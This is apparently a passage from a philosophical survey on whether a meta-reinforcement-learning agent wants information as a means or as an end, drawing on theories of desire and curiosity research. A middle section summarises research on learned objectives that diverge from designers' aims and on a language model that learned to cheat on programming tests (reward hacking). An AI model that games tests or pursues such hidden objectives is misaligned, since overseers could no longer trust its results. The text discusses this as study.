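- It avoids giving the extra state no work to do, since a rational person who has the end and the belief is already disposed to act as if they wanted the means.
- It explains why instrumental desires don't outlive what they depend on.

Cox puts most weight on the last of these. If an instrumental desire were a separate state, it should sometimes persist after the person has lost the end or the belief that produced it. Cox says that any such stray instrumental desires in human psychology remain unobserved. Smith had asked why a desire should vanish just because something far back in its history has vanished. Cox thinks this was too hasty, because an effect can go on depending on its cause, as a light stays on only while its switch is on. But the constitutive hypothesis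 implies this continuing dependence, while the causal hypothesis has to assume it. Cox regards the question as empirical and thinks cognitive science might one day settle it directly.

### Whether stray desires exist

Some think that stray instrumental desires do occur. In *Structural Rationality in Desire*, Gregory (2024) imagines someone who plans to visit a café next week because he believes its coffee is good. A friend then tells him the coffee is awful, and he believes it. But he hasn't connected this with his plan, so when asked, he says that the coffee is bad and that he still wants to go to the café next week.

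Gregory denies that this desire has become a final one. If someone reminded the man that he had only ever wanted to go because of the coffee, he would almost certainly stop wanting to go. So an instrumental desire that no longer serves its purpose lasts only until the person notices this, whereas a final desire would survive the reminder.

Gregory also bases an argument on memory. A shopper can remember wanting eggs, milk and honey without remembering what each was for, and a shopping list would be much less useful if this were impossible. This suggests people store some instrumental desires separately from the reasons for them. Gregory concedes that a defender of Smith could instead explain the list as a disposition to attend to the right items in the shop.

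The café case is invented, but it is ordinary, and it weakens Cox's claim that nobody has come across stray desires. Smith himself described a related failure in an earlier paper, *Reason and Desire* (1988), in which a man wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is one, yet doesn't want to buy it. Smith calls this a fairly gross kind of irrationality, which implies that it can happen. If people can fail to form a desire for the means, they probably sometimes fail to give one up too.

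The means-only view of the learned explorer can survive without the constitutive hypothesis. An appetite can be derived in role whether it consists in the want behind it or only depends on that want causally. The view does need the agent's exploration to keep depending on its usefulness. If stray desires are possible, exploration may respond to changes in its usefulness more slowly and less reliably than Cox supposed.

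### A network without beliefs about means

A more serious objection is that the learned explorer may have no belief about means at all. During training, the outer loop made looking in cabinets more likely because tokens followed. The link between looking and tokens may exist only in that history, without being represented in the finished network. Gregory's shopper once knew why he wanted the eggs, but the network may never have represented a reason for opening cabinets, because training took the place of reasoning.

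If so, the agent's exploring would not be an instrumental desire on Smith's account, because half of what makes up such a desire would be missing. We would also have no reason to expect the agent to stop exploring when tokens stopped mattering. Smith's question about desires with distant causes applies fully here, because task reward shaped the network only in the past, before its weights were frozen.

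In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin gives the view some support by arguing that reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, is sensitive to the instrumental value of what a system does. It produces systems that do well over a whole episode by exploiting how their outputs affect what they encounter next. Looking in the cabinet early is a clear example. But this sensitivity is primarily a property of the training, and a network can benefit from it without representing why its actions work.

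The value estimate that many of these agents compute is a better candidate for the missing belief. If an agent's estimate is higher when it has looked and has visits left than when it has looked and has none, it carries something like the information that looking is useful later. Whether this amounts to a belief depends partly on one's theory of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes philosophers who treat desires and beliefs as matters of interpretation, and who hold that people should credit a creature with an instrumental desire when they already have good grounds to credit it with the end and the belief. On that approach, the agent needs no separate inner sentence about cabinets and tokens. Its exploring only has to vary as one would expect if it had the belief, which can be checked.

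### What the view predicts

Let $c$ be the task reward an agent can expect to lose now by looking, and let $I$ be the value of the information. If the agent wants information only as a means, and can tell how $I$ and $c$ compare, it will look when

$$I > c$$

and not when $I$ is smaller than $c$. If it also wants information for its own sake, as strongly as it wants $w$ points of task reward, it will look when

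$$I + w > c$$

On the means-only view, the learned explorer's $w$ is zero. When the information is useless, $I$ is zero too, so the agent should not give up even a small reward to get it.

In the room, we can state this as the shelf reward above which a robot should leave a new cabinet closed. The cabinet still holds 5 points in one room out of ten, and the robots do not discount future rewards.

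| | Last visit | First of three visits |
|---|---|---|
| Learned explorer that wants information only as a means | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Bonus agent with a bonus of 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.75 |

As in the two-box example, the last visit is the clearest test. If a learned explorer still opens the cabinet on that visit when the shelf offers, say, 0.9, it is either giving up reward for something other than tokens or making a mistake.

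The agent can be mistaken, because the prediction concerns what it can tell. A robot that doesn't know it is on its last visit may have a good instrumental reason to look. The robot that trained where three cabinets in ten were full would open them on a last visit as long as the shelf offered less than 1.5. To tell such a robot from a bonus agent, one could let each learn that nothing in the cabinet will earn it points. The mistaken robot's threshold should then fall to zero, while the bonus agent's should stay at 0.6.

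Cox's pattern also implies that if the end, getting tokens, stopped mattering to the robot, and crossing the room had any disadvantage, the robot should stay by the door. This prediction is harder to test on a frozen agent, because taking the tokens away removes only the means of satisfying any desire it may have for them.

In Gregory's example, a man goes on wanting to visit a café until he connects it with the bad coffee. A similar delay can be allowed for a robot, which might open one or two more cabinets after looking has become useless. If its exploring faded once it had clear evidence that exploring was useless, that would fit a stray instrumental desire. If the exploring continued and left the agent worse off, even though the agent used the same evidence to guide its other choices, it would be hard to maintain that $w$ is zero.

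## The view that exploring has become an end in itself

A learned explorer began to search because searching led to tokens. People sometimes take up an activity as a means to something else and still want to do it after the original reason has gone. If training can have the same effect on a network, the agent could now want information as an end, although nobody rewarded it for information.

### Money and virtue

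The best-known example is money. Mill observes in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since its only worth is what it buys. Yet many people come to want it for itself. Their desire to possess it is often stronger than their desire to spend it, and keeps growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade. If they wanted money only as a means, their desire for it should fade too.

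Mill's explanation is association. Money has helped people get so many of the things they want that they come to want money for itself. He thinks the same happens with virtue, which people first value because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain. He approves of this change, because someone who loves virtue for itself will act well even when it brings none of its usual benefits, and he holds that the general happiness depends on people being like this.

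Mill was writing about people, but a final desire for information could be useful to an artificial agent in a similar way. Working out what a piece of information is worth is hard, and a network that did it badly might collect more tokens over many rooms if it wanted information for its own sake.

Mill held that people want only happiness for its own sake, and that for the miser money has become a part of happiness rather than a second end. The philosopher G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that coins are not part of anyone's pleasant feelings and that Mill had confused a means to an end with a part of that end. This objection weakens Mill's claim that happiness is the only end, but not his observation that misers want money for itself. If that observation is right and money can't be part of happiness, then the miser has two ends.

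Mill thought that wanting something for its own sake and finding it pleasant are the same thing, so the miser's happiness at having money shows that money has become an end for him. This test is harder to apply to a robot, because nobody knows whether a robot finds anything pleasant. The evidence has to come from what the robot does and how it works.

### Functional autonomy and its critics

Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for the pattern seen in his absorbed student. He compared such motives to a tree, which grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. He also described a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker, and a workman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job even when careful work costs him money.

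Allport also mentions curiosity, which psychologists had often classed as an instinct, along with maternal care and workmanship. He argued that if any of these is acquired, it must be an autonomous motive, because it is as tenacious as an instinct is supposed to be.

The workman is a strong case because he keeps to his standards at his own expense. Some of the animal evidence is much weaker. In one experiment, a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky coating, and the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often a month later, when no trace of irritation remained. Molluscs that burrow in time with the tide keep up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides. A mollusc may just have an internal clock, and nobody would say that it wants to burrow at high tide for its own sake. A frozen network's routine could be similar, except that it would never fade.

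Allport expected behaviourists to object that conditioning could explain his cases without any new motives. On their account, an angler who has always fished in fine weather might feel like fishing whenever the barometer at home points to "fair", because good weather has become a trigger. Allport thought this left people's interests to chance. Someone with a real interest looks for opportunities to pursue it, gets round obstacles and holds back conflicting impulses. The same disagreement could arise over the learned explorer, since a closed cabinet might simply trigger it to walk across the room.

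The other objection came from the psychologist William McDougall, who argued that if practice can turn a means into a motive, the skills people practise most should motivate them most. But people usually walk, speak and dress for some further reason, however well they do it. Allport accepted this and narrowed his principle. He said that a skill provides its own motive while it is still imperfect, as with a child learning to walk or a new driver, and becomes just a tool once mastered. Lasting interests survive because nobody ever finishes with them, as with a scholar whose problems are never completely solved.

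Once the learned explorer's weights are frozen, its skill at searching can't improve, so under Allport's amendment that skill should serve only other motives. But every new room is something the agent doesn't yet know, so the amended principle allows a lasting interest in unfamiliar places, though not in the act of searching. Allport describes such changes in motive better than he explains them, and whether training could produce one depends on the mechanism.

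### How association could create a new end

Timothy Schroeder, whose reward theory of desire seemed to favour the means-only view, also proposed a way for new final desires to form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a young child who wants a full stomach and a dry bottom for their own sake. The child's mother is often present just before it gets either one. If the child notices this, it will want her presence as a means. But even if it doesn't, the learning that follows each satisfied desire will tend to make it want her presence as an end in itself.

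This mechanism requires no reasoning and no belief about means, which makes it an attractive explanation for a network that may have neither. The outer loop also roughly fits the mechanism, because over thousands of blocks the agent finds something out before it collects tokens, and the reward for the tokens strengthens whatever led to them.

The resemblance is incomplete, however. On the reward theory, the child wants its mother's presence for its own sake only if her presence itself comes to count as a reward, and so helps drive further learning, rather than just predicting reward. The mouse that came to value a sound because cheese followed it would gradually stop valuing the sound if the cheese stopped coming. If it corrects half its error each time, a value of 1 falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The sound's value is therefore still derived in role. The sound would become an end only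 if something stopped this decline, and nothing in the simple learning rule does.

In meta-reinforcement learning, the training program fixes the outer loop's reward, and training does not make information part of that reward. Schroeder's mechanism can therefore apply to a learned explorer only if the outer loop has built an inner loop that treats information as a reward. Such an agent would learn, within a single block, to repeat actions that had given it new information, just as it learns to repeat actions that earn tokens.

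Researchers could test for this by giving the robot a choice between two corridors, neither of which helps it earn tokens. One leads to a cabinet with a different picture inside on every visit, and the other leads to a bare wall. If the robot came to prefer the first corridor, and no such preference had helped it earn tokens during training, its inner loop would be treating new information, or perhaps just novelty, as a reward.

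Peter Railton offers a different account in a chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017). He describes a desire as a state with several connected parts. A person has a favourable attitude towards something, which leads them to expect that it will be satisfying or beneficial and moves them to pursue it. The attitude then strengthens or weakens depending on whether the thing meets that expectation. Experience therefore corrects desires much as it corrects beliefs.

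Railton's main example is a lawyer who works for years to become a partner in a leading New York firm, succeeds, and finds that she doesn't want this life after all. Railton thinks a change in her beliefs can't be the whole explanation. A traditional philosopher would say it is, because she wanted a satisfying life all along and was wrong about how to get one. Railton cites Hume's observation that people often prefer a small advantage now to a larger one later, even when they are fully convinced that the later one is better. Their beliefs are already correct, so their desires need correcting.

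On this account, people can acquire new final desires by coming to see new things in a favourable light. Railton points out that adults want things for their own sake that they didn't want as infants. Even basic appetites are less tied to bodily needs than psychologists once thought. When researchers kept dogs' stomachs full through a tube, the dogs still wanted to eat when they saw food. Similarly, an agent that had often benefited from knowing its surroundings might come to expect something good from knowing them, regardless of what followed.

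But Railton gives less support to an independent want than Allport does. Allport emphasises that acquired motives can be stubborn, whereas in Railton's model a desire weakens when its object keeps disappointing. On this model, a routine that no experience could alter would lack an essential part of a desire. In a frozen agent, only the inner loop could make the necessary corrections. Railton also locates the favourable attitude in the brain's affective system, which tracks value and guides attention and action, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a network. He does note that engineers commonly build intelligent systems that act on expectations and then correct those expectations.

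### What training selects

AI researchers have made a similar argument without a theory of desire. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches through actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself a search of this kind, and it can produce a network that is also an optimizer. Training selects networks for how well they perform, so the network's own objective may differ from the one its designers used if pursuing it gave good results during training.

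They imagine a robot that learns to clean a room but whose objective is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well in training because the dust is on the floor. In a house with a potted plant, it might vacuum up the soil, which it never did in training, because its objective is to fill the vacuum cleaner, which was only a by-product of cleaning well.

Information could become an objective in the same way. A robot that wanted only information would seldom stop to collect tokens, so training would eliminate it. A more plausible result is a robot that wants tokens but also has some desire for information. Suppose it makes three visits to each room and values a first look in the cabinet at 0.6 points. Like the bonus agent, it will look first when the shelf offers less than 1.75 points, while a robot without this extra desire stops at 1.25. The two robots earn different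 task rewards only in rooms where the shelf offers between 1.25 and 1.75 points. At 1.5, looking first brings in 4.2 points on average and always going to the shelf brings in 4.5, so the extra desire lowers the robot's reward by 0.3. If one training room in a hundred is like this and the shelf offers 1 point in all the others, the average loss is 0.003 points per room, less than a thousandth of the robot's total. If no training room has a shelf value in that range, the robot loses no points, and task reward does not train the desire away.

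It doesn't make training favour the desire either. Whether the desire arises would depend on which solutions are easiest for the network to learn. A simple preference for finding things out might be easier to learn than an accurate estimate of what information is worth. Norman and Clune make a similar suggestion, that agents could learn rules of thumb that mimic a liking for novelty. Such a preference would do more harm to performance across a wider range of training tasks. AdA's tasks included dead ends that penalised careless experiments, so an indiscriminate preference for trying things should have been less likely to survive training there than in a small set of similar rooms.

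In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner (2022) argues against assuming that a trained agent wants reward. When an agent is rewarded for putting away trash, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. Those computations may have concerned the trash without representing the reward. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the agent, and treats what the trained agent pursues as a separate question.

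If Turner is right, the means-only view can't infer that the learned explorer wants tokens just from the fact that tokens earned it reward. But the argument applies equally to the bonus agent, since rewarding it for novelty doesn't guarantee that it wants novelty. Turner's argument therefore removes the easiest reason for thinking that the two robots have different ends, but it doesn't show that either wants information for its own sake.

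A later experiment supports the idea that training can strengthen more than the rewarded result. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner told a language model to cheat on programming tests, discarded every answer that cheated, and trained the model on the rest with the instruction removed. The model then cheated more often than before, even though it had trained only on honest solutions. Its written reasoning had focused on cheating, and training strengthened that too. Unlike the outer loop of a learned explorer, this method trains the model to copy selected answers, but in both cases a good result can reinforce whatever thinking came with it.

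Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations*, give more weight to the possibility that agents do seek reward. In their model, a pattern of thought gains influence to the extent that training selects the behaviour it produces. Training would strongly favour an agent that wants reward, but also one with another goal that makes being selected useful, or one with a patchwork of motives that happens to score highly. A learned explorer with a modest final desire for information would belong to the patchwork group. Behaviour during training can't distinguish these agents, since they may all behave the same way.

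### Habit or want

All these arguments allow something to persist after its original purpose has gone, but a habit can persist in the same way. Mill himself wrote that the will begins as the child of desire but can later come under the control of habit, so that people continue to do things they no longer want, sometimes without noticing until afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about machines with the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because someone designed it to, but isn't trying to achieve anything. A trained network might likewise contain an effective routine for exploring without having any objective.

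A defender of the view can reply that wants and habits lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Many philosophers rule out such cases by saying that wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The agent should therefore find new means when the usual one fails, and stop when it has what it wants. It should also be willing to give something up, as Allport's workman does, and it should give up less when it has less to gain.

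Suppose the robot trained only with ordinary wooden cabinets, and researchers then change the room in three ways. First, the door sticks, but the robot can see inside by turning a mirror. Second, a glass door shows from across the room that the cabinet is empty. Third, on the robot's last visit, the cabinet is locked and its contents are out of reach, but the robot can pay 0.1 points to turn the mirror and see them. If it understands each situation, it should behave as follows:

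| What drives the robot | Door sticks, visits left | Glass door, empty cabinet | Locked, last visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed routine | Keeps pulling at the door | Opens it | Pulls at the door |
| A desire for open doors | Looks for another way to open it | Opens it | Looks for a way to open it |
| A desire for information as a means | Turns the mirror | Leaves it closed | Saves the 0.1 points |
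| A final desire for information | Turns the mirror | Leaves it closed | Pays, if it wants to know enough |

The desire for open doors needs its own row because training could have turned something that merely accompanied information into an end. Just as misers want money for its own sake, a robot could want doors open without caring what is behind them.

If the robot turned the mirror in the first test, that would be evidence against a fixed routine, but it would fit either an instrumental or a final desire for information. The last test distinguishes between the two. If the robot paid for a useless view only once, that would be weak evidence of a final desire, since it might think the view would somehow help it, or might have a stray instrumental desire that would fade once it put the facts together. If it kept paying for views it understood to be useless, and stopped when the price rose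 above some steady level, its behavior would be much harder to explain without a final desire.

We would learn less if the robot failed the first test, because an agent may want something and still lack the skill to get it in a new way. AdA, for example, never discovered that it could push objects together with a third object, even though doing so would have earned it reward. Researchers would therefore first have to check that the robot can use a mirror to find tokens.

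## The view that the answer depends on the timescale

A fox eats because it is hungry. Foxes get hungry because, over many generations, those that ate when their bodies needed food left more offspring. Hunger therefore serves reproduction, but the fox does not want food in order to reproduce, and presumably does not know that the two are connected. Likewise, people who use contraception still want sex when it can't lead to children.

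On this view, people disagree about the learned explorer partly because they have different timescales in mind. Over the whole of training, its exploration is derived, since the outer loop kept it only because it increased task reward. But while exploring a single room, the finished network may seek information for its own sake, which would make its exploration basic.

The fox's hunger is "derived" in a slightly looser sense than the student's interest in his subject. Allport's student took up the subject to please his parents, so one want grew out of another. Hunger evolved because it served reproduction, not because anything wanted offspring. A robot, by contrast, has a designer who wants something. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a designer's purposes from a robot's desires, and uses the word "need" for a desire that the designer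 has hardwired. Some needs are for information, such as having enough pictures of fruit to train an image classifier. The paper compares needs to the motivations that animals inherit, and an exploration bonus would fit the comparison well.

### Inborn curiosity

The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation comes from a few bodily drives, such as hunger and thirst, or from things an animal has learned to associate with relieving them. On this theory, an animal would be curious only because exploring earlier in its life had led to food or comfort.

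The 2010 paper *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* gives several reasons why most psychologists rejected this account of curiosity. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with anything. A signal that predicts food loses its appeal if food stops following it, but the chance to explore keeps its appeal without any such pairing. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach it.

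The paper concludes that evolution built curiosity into animals because it helped them survive and reproduce. If so, curiosity is like the fox's hunger. It exists because it was useful, but an animal's interest in a new place does not depend on expecting food there.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated this process. They gave an agent a reward function, let it learn from that reward for a whole lifetime, and measured its fitness, which was a separate score that the agent never received. They repeated this in many environments and for thousands of reward functions, looking for

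$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big]$$

where $E$ is an environment drawn at random, $h$ is the life history of an agent that learns from reward $r$ in that environment, and $F(h)$ is its fitness.

In one experiment, the agent lived in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 on every step it was not hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The best of 3,240 reward functions gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

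Relief from thirst was a reward in its own right for the winning agent, although water affected fitness only by allowing the agent to eat.

A second experiment used two boxes. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, there was food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. These were the best of 54,000 reward functions:

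| Situation | Food throughout life | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

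When food was available throughout the agent's life, opening a box earned a positive reward even if the agent then failed to eat. In the other version, food appeared only halfway through its life. Opening a box then only reduced the penalty for being hungry, but that was enough to make the agent open boxes while they were still empty. When food appeared, the agent immediately began eating at a nearly constant rate, while an agent with the best reward based on fitness alone still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

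The agent received the same reward for opening a box however well it knew the box. Its behaviour therefore looks more like a desire for open boxes than for information, although Singh and colleagues describe it as play and exploration.

A foraging experiment in the 2010 paper comes closer to curiosity. The agent looked for a worm at the ends of three dead-end corridors and could see it only from the same square. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The researchers searched over rewards of the form

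$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is a novelty bonus that grows back over time.

The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus. An agent using these weights ate an average of 409 worms in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 61, and an agent rewarded only for eating ate about 1. This last agent planned as though its current observation contained everything relevant, so it wrongly expected food where it had eaten before, and it got stuck.

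*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* concludes that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. Sex leads to offspring more directly than childhood play does, but neither is reproductive success itself. This is a claim about how closely a reward is connected to fitness, so it leaves open whether animals want sex or play more for its own sake.

### Why a limited agent can need a different goal

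Rewarding an agent for something other than fitness can increase its fitness. The 2010 paper cites an explanation by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. A creature that fully understood how the world worked would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible. Real creatures lack this understanding, so they do better if they also want things that usually lead to descendants, such as food and sex.

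Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested a similar idea in the three corridors. In one experiment, the agent could always see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. When it couldn't plan at all, it moved at random, so its reward made no difference. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, it could find a route to the worm from anywhere, and rewarding only eating worked best. Between these extremes, the novelty bonus helped, in some cases as much as planning two steps further would have.

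They also hid the worm again and ran the agents for 200,000 steps. The agent with the bonus ate 0.0745 worms per step, while an agent rewarded only for eating ate fewer than two worms in the whole run. A more capable agent, which remembered the corridors it had checked and took account of what it might learn, ate 0.1153 worms per step without any bonus.

The most useful extra reward isn't always one for novelty. In another environment, the agent's sensors couldn't tell two squares in a dark room apart. The best reward slightly favoured actions the agent had seldom tried, but strongly penalised places where its predictions were poor. This led the agent to go around the dark room, whereas a bonus for failed predictions would have drawn it in. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for an agent rewarded only for eating.

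These results fit the idea that wanting information for its own sake could help a learned explorer that is bad at judging what information is worth. The comparison is limited because Sorg and colleagues varied only the reward and kept the agent's planning and memory fixed. The outer loop in RL² can improve how the network uses its memory, so there is less need to compensate for a fixed weakness.

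### When training writes the reward function

In the experiments above, the researchers chose a few features for the reward and searched for the best weights. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, instead trained a recurrent network to produce the reward. At the start of each lifetime, a new agent begins with random weights $\theta$ and learns only from the rewards this network gives it. The reward network, whose weights are $\eta$, can see the agent's whole history, including the task rewards. The outer loop changes $\eta$ in the direction

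$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,G^{\text{life}}_t\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\;\nabla_\eta \theta_t\Big]$$

The first factor is the task reward the agent collects over the rest of its lifetime. The second is how the agent's weights would have to change to make its action more probable. The third is how a small change in the reward network would have changed those weights. Training therefore favours reward functions that lead agents to learn actions followed by a lot of task reward.

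In one of their tests, Empty Rooms, agents searched for a hidden goal whose location changed with each lifetime of 200 trials. The trained reward network rewarded agents for visiting new places until they found the goal, and then for returning to it. New agents learned faster from these rewards than from task reward with a count-based bonus, which kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it.

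In another test, each object's value stayed fixed for a whole lifetime. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The reward network led the agent to try A and C in the first few trials and then return to whichever was better, while penalising visits to B throughout. B's exact value was also unknown, but learning it could never have been useful because C was always worth at least as much.

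Nobody designed this reward to include novelty, and training favoured rewarding novelty only because that led to more task reward. Yet each new agent is rewarded for reaching an unvisited place just as the learned explorer is rewarded for a token. If reward marks an end, the agent is interested in new places as an end, even though that interest arose as a means.

The reward for novelty stops once the agent has found the goal, but this doesn't show that the agent wanted novelty only as a means. The thing that ends a desire need not be what the desire is for. A fox stops eating when it is full, and nobody concludes that it wanted food only as a means. The answer also depends on what counts as the agent. If the reward network is part of the agent, the whole system seeks new places only while they may help it find the goal, much as a learned explorer would. If the agent is only the part that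 learns from the reward, it has no access to that reason for seeking them.

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Alet, Schneider and colleagues searched for short computer programs that calculate an exploration bonus. They hypothesized that curiosity evolved because exploring early in life leads to high rewards later. They generated about 52,000 programs of up to seven operations and tested half of them in a simple grid world. The best-performing program, which had only five operations, trains a network to predict the agent's action from what the agent sees afterwards. It gives a large bonus when the network's predictions from two successive views differ greatly.

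These programs are weaker evidence that task reward can produce curiosity, because Alet and colleagues scored them by how many different squares the agent visited. Task reward came in only when they searched for a way to combine the bonus $i_t$ with the task reward $r_t$, using a simulated moon landing. For small bonuses, the best combination was approximately

$$\hat{r}_t \approx \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right) i_t + \frac{t}{T}\, r_t$$

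where $t$ is the agent's age and $T$ the length of its life. The agent begins life rewarded only for curiosity and ends it rewarded only for the task. So the search on a task with reward found when curiosity should fade, but the curiosity itself came from a search that already favoured exploring.

### What the agent learns to do and what it learns to want

Zheng and colleagues point out that their method can be seen as a version of RL² with the weights divided in two. The reward network holds knowledge of what to do, and the agent's weights hold knowledge of how to do it. Both methods use task reward to train agents that explore, but RL² stores the result in the weights that choose actions, while Zheng and colleagues' method stores it in a reward function that later agents learn from.

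RL² agents did better on the original tasks than new agents that learned from the trained reward function, because the RL² agents already knew how to get around. The researchers then reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. The RL² agents now did poorly, while the new agents still did well. The reward function also worked for agents that could move diagonally and for agents with a different learning algorithm.

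This seems to fit the idea that an agent with a real want will find new means when the old ones fail. But the new agents had a whole lifetime to learn the reversed controls by changing their weights, while the RL² agents' weights were frozen. People whose hands were swapped might also perform badly for a while without wanting anything different. RL² agents trained with many different controls might have adapted too.

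The learned explorer and the bonus agent therefore differ in two ways, and either difference can occur without the other:

| | What produced the exploring | Where the result is stored | Does novelty itself count as reward in later learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus agent | A designer's choice | Reward function | Yes |
| Curious animal | Natural selection | Inborn reward system | Apparently |
| Zheng and colleagues' agent | Task reward over many lifetimes | Reward network | Yes, until the goal is found |
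| Learned explorer | Task reward over many blocks | Weights that choose actions | Not in the outer loop, and perhaps not in the inner loop |

The agent that learns from a trained reward network has the same history as the learned explorer, but it also has a reward for novelty, like the bonus agent. So the learned explorer's history alone doesn't show that it can't want information as an end. It is also a mistake to treat the learned explorer like a curious animal just because task reward came first for both, since nobody has shown that its training produced anything like an inborn reward for novelty.

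### Is the outer loop like evolution or like a lifetime?

If the outer loop is like evolution, task reward corresponds to fitness, and the learned explorer need not want tokens, just as the fox need not want offspring. If the outer loop is like learning within a lifetime, task reward corresponds to something the animal already wants, such as food. Exploring would then be a strategy the agent had learned for getting that reward.

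A theory of the brain supports the second comparison. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) propose that both loops operate in one animal. In their account, dopamine signals errors in predicting reward, and these signals slowly adjust the connections in the prefrontal cortex. After practice on many related tasks, the activity in these connections becomes a second, faster learning system that works without further changes to the connections.

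The idea was tested by simulating experiments on people and animals. In one experiment, people chose between two options whose chances of reward were sometimes stable and sometimes changed often. People learned faster from each outcome when those chances changed often. A trained network with frozen weights did the same, and about 37% of its memory units tracked how unstable the task was. The network learned from outcomes at a rate orders of magnitude higher than the rate at which training had changed its weights.

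A network can reproduce an animal's behaviour without working the way the animal's brain does. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, called the earlier evidence "scarce" and tested the theory more directly. Mice chose between two water spouts, and the better spout changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over several weeks, the mice got better at following these changes. When the researchers used light to block the strengthening of connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, mice improved more slowly from session to session. The same treatment did not stop mice that were already experts from learning from trial to trial.

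Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, found related changes in four rats foraging in three patches. The chance of a reward in a patch fell while a rat stayed there and recovered after the rat left. Over several days, the rats learned to visit a poorer patch briefly and then return to the best one, even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them. Their patterns of prefrontal activity changed as they learned this.

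Both studies suggest that something like an outer loop can operate within a single life, although Hattori and colleagues note that the brain's learning rules may differ from those of artificial networks. Neither study tested whether animals come to want information. Both also leave a role for evolution, because dopamine can train the prefrontal cortex only if something has already determined what counts as reward. For the learned explorer, the designer determined this by choosing the task reward.

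The outer loop also differs from evolution in that it gives credit to individual actions, while evolution favours or eliminates whole animals. A learned explorer receives its task reward at every step and needs it to decide what to do next, but no animal receives a signal of its fitness. Evolution could not easily have produced a fox that pursued offspring as such, because a fox can't tell which of its actions will lead to more descendants. A learned explorer can observe what training selected for, so there is less need for training to give it a substitute goal.

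In other ways, the learned explorer is less like an animal that has learned from its own experience. Its memory is cleared after each block, so it has no memory of the rooms where exploring led to reward. The outer loop also stops once the weights are frozen, whereas an animal's brain continues to adjust. If exploring stopped bringing an animal anything it wanted, the slow learning that built the habit could also weaken it. In a frozen network, only the inner loop could respond. In this respect, the network's tendency to explore is more like an inborn trait, although training may have shaped it much as experience shapes an animal's habits.

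### Whether the view dissolves the question

If the learned explorer wants information as a means on one timescale and as an end on another, both sides may seem to be right and to differ only in which timescale they consider.

Specifying a timescale doesn't settle the question. The claim that exploring is derived over the course of training is about where exploring came from. Supporters of the means-only view also claim that the finished agent would stop seeking information if it could tell that the information wouldn't help it get tokens. Their opponents deny this about the same agent at the same time.

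Two agents that learned to explore could earn the same task reward throughout training even if only one of them would give up a fraction of a point just to see inside a cabinet. Their exploration would derive from task reward in the same sense, but only the agent willing to give up reward would want information partly for its own sake.

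## The view that neither agent wants anything, and what is inside the trained network

The answers so far assume that the robots want something. A sceptic can accept everything they imply about training and behaviour and still reject that assumption. Gardeners say that a dry plant wants water without meaning to describe its mind. Saying that the bonus agent has an appetite for novelty may likewise be shorthand for what causes it to open cabinets.

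### Radioman

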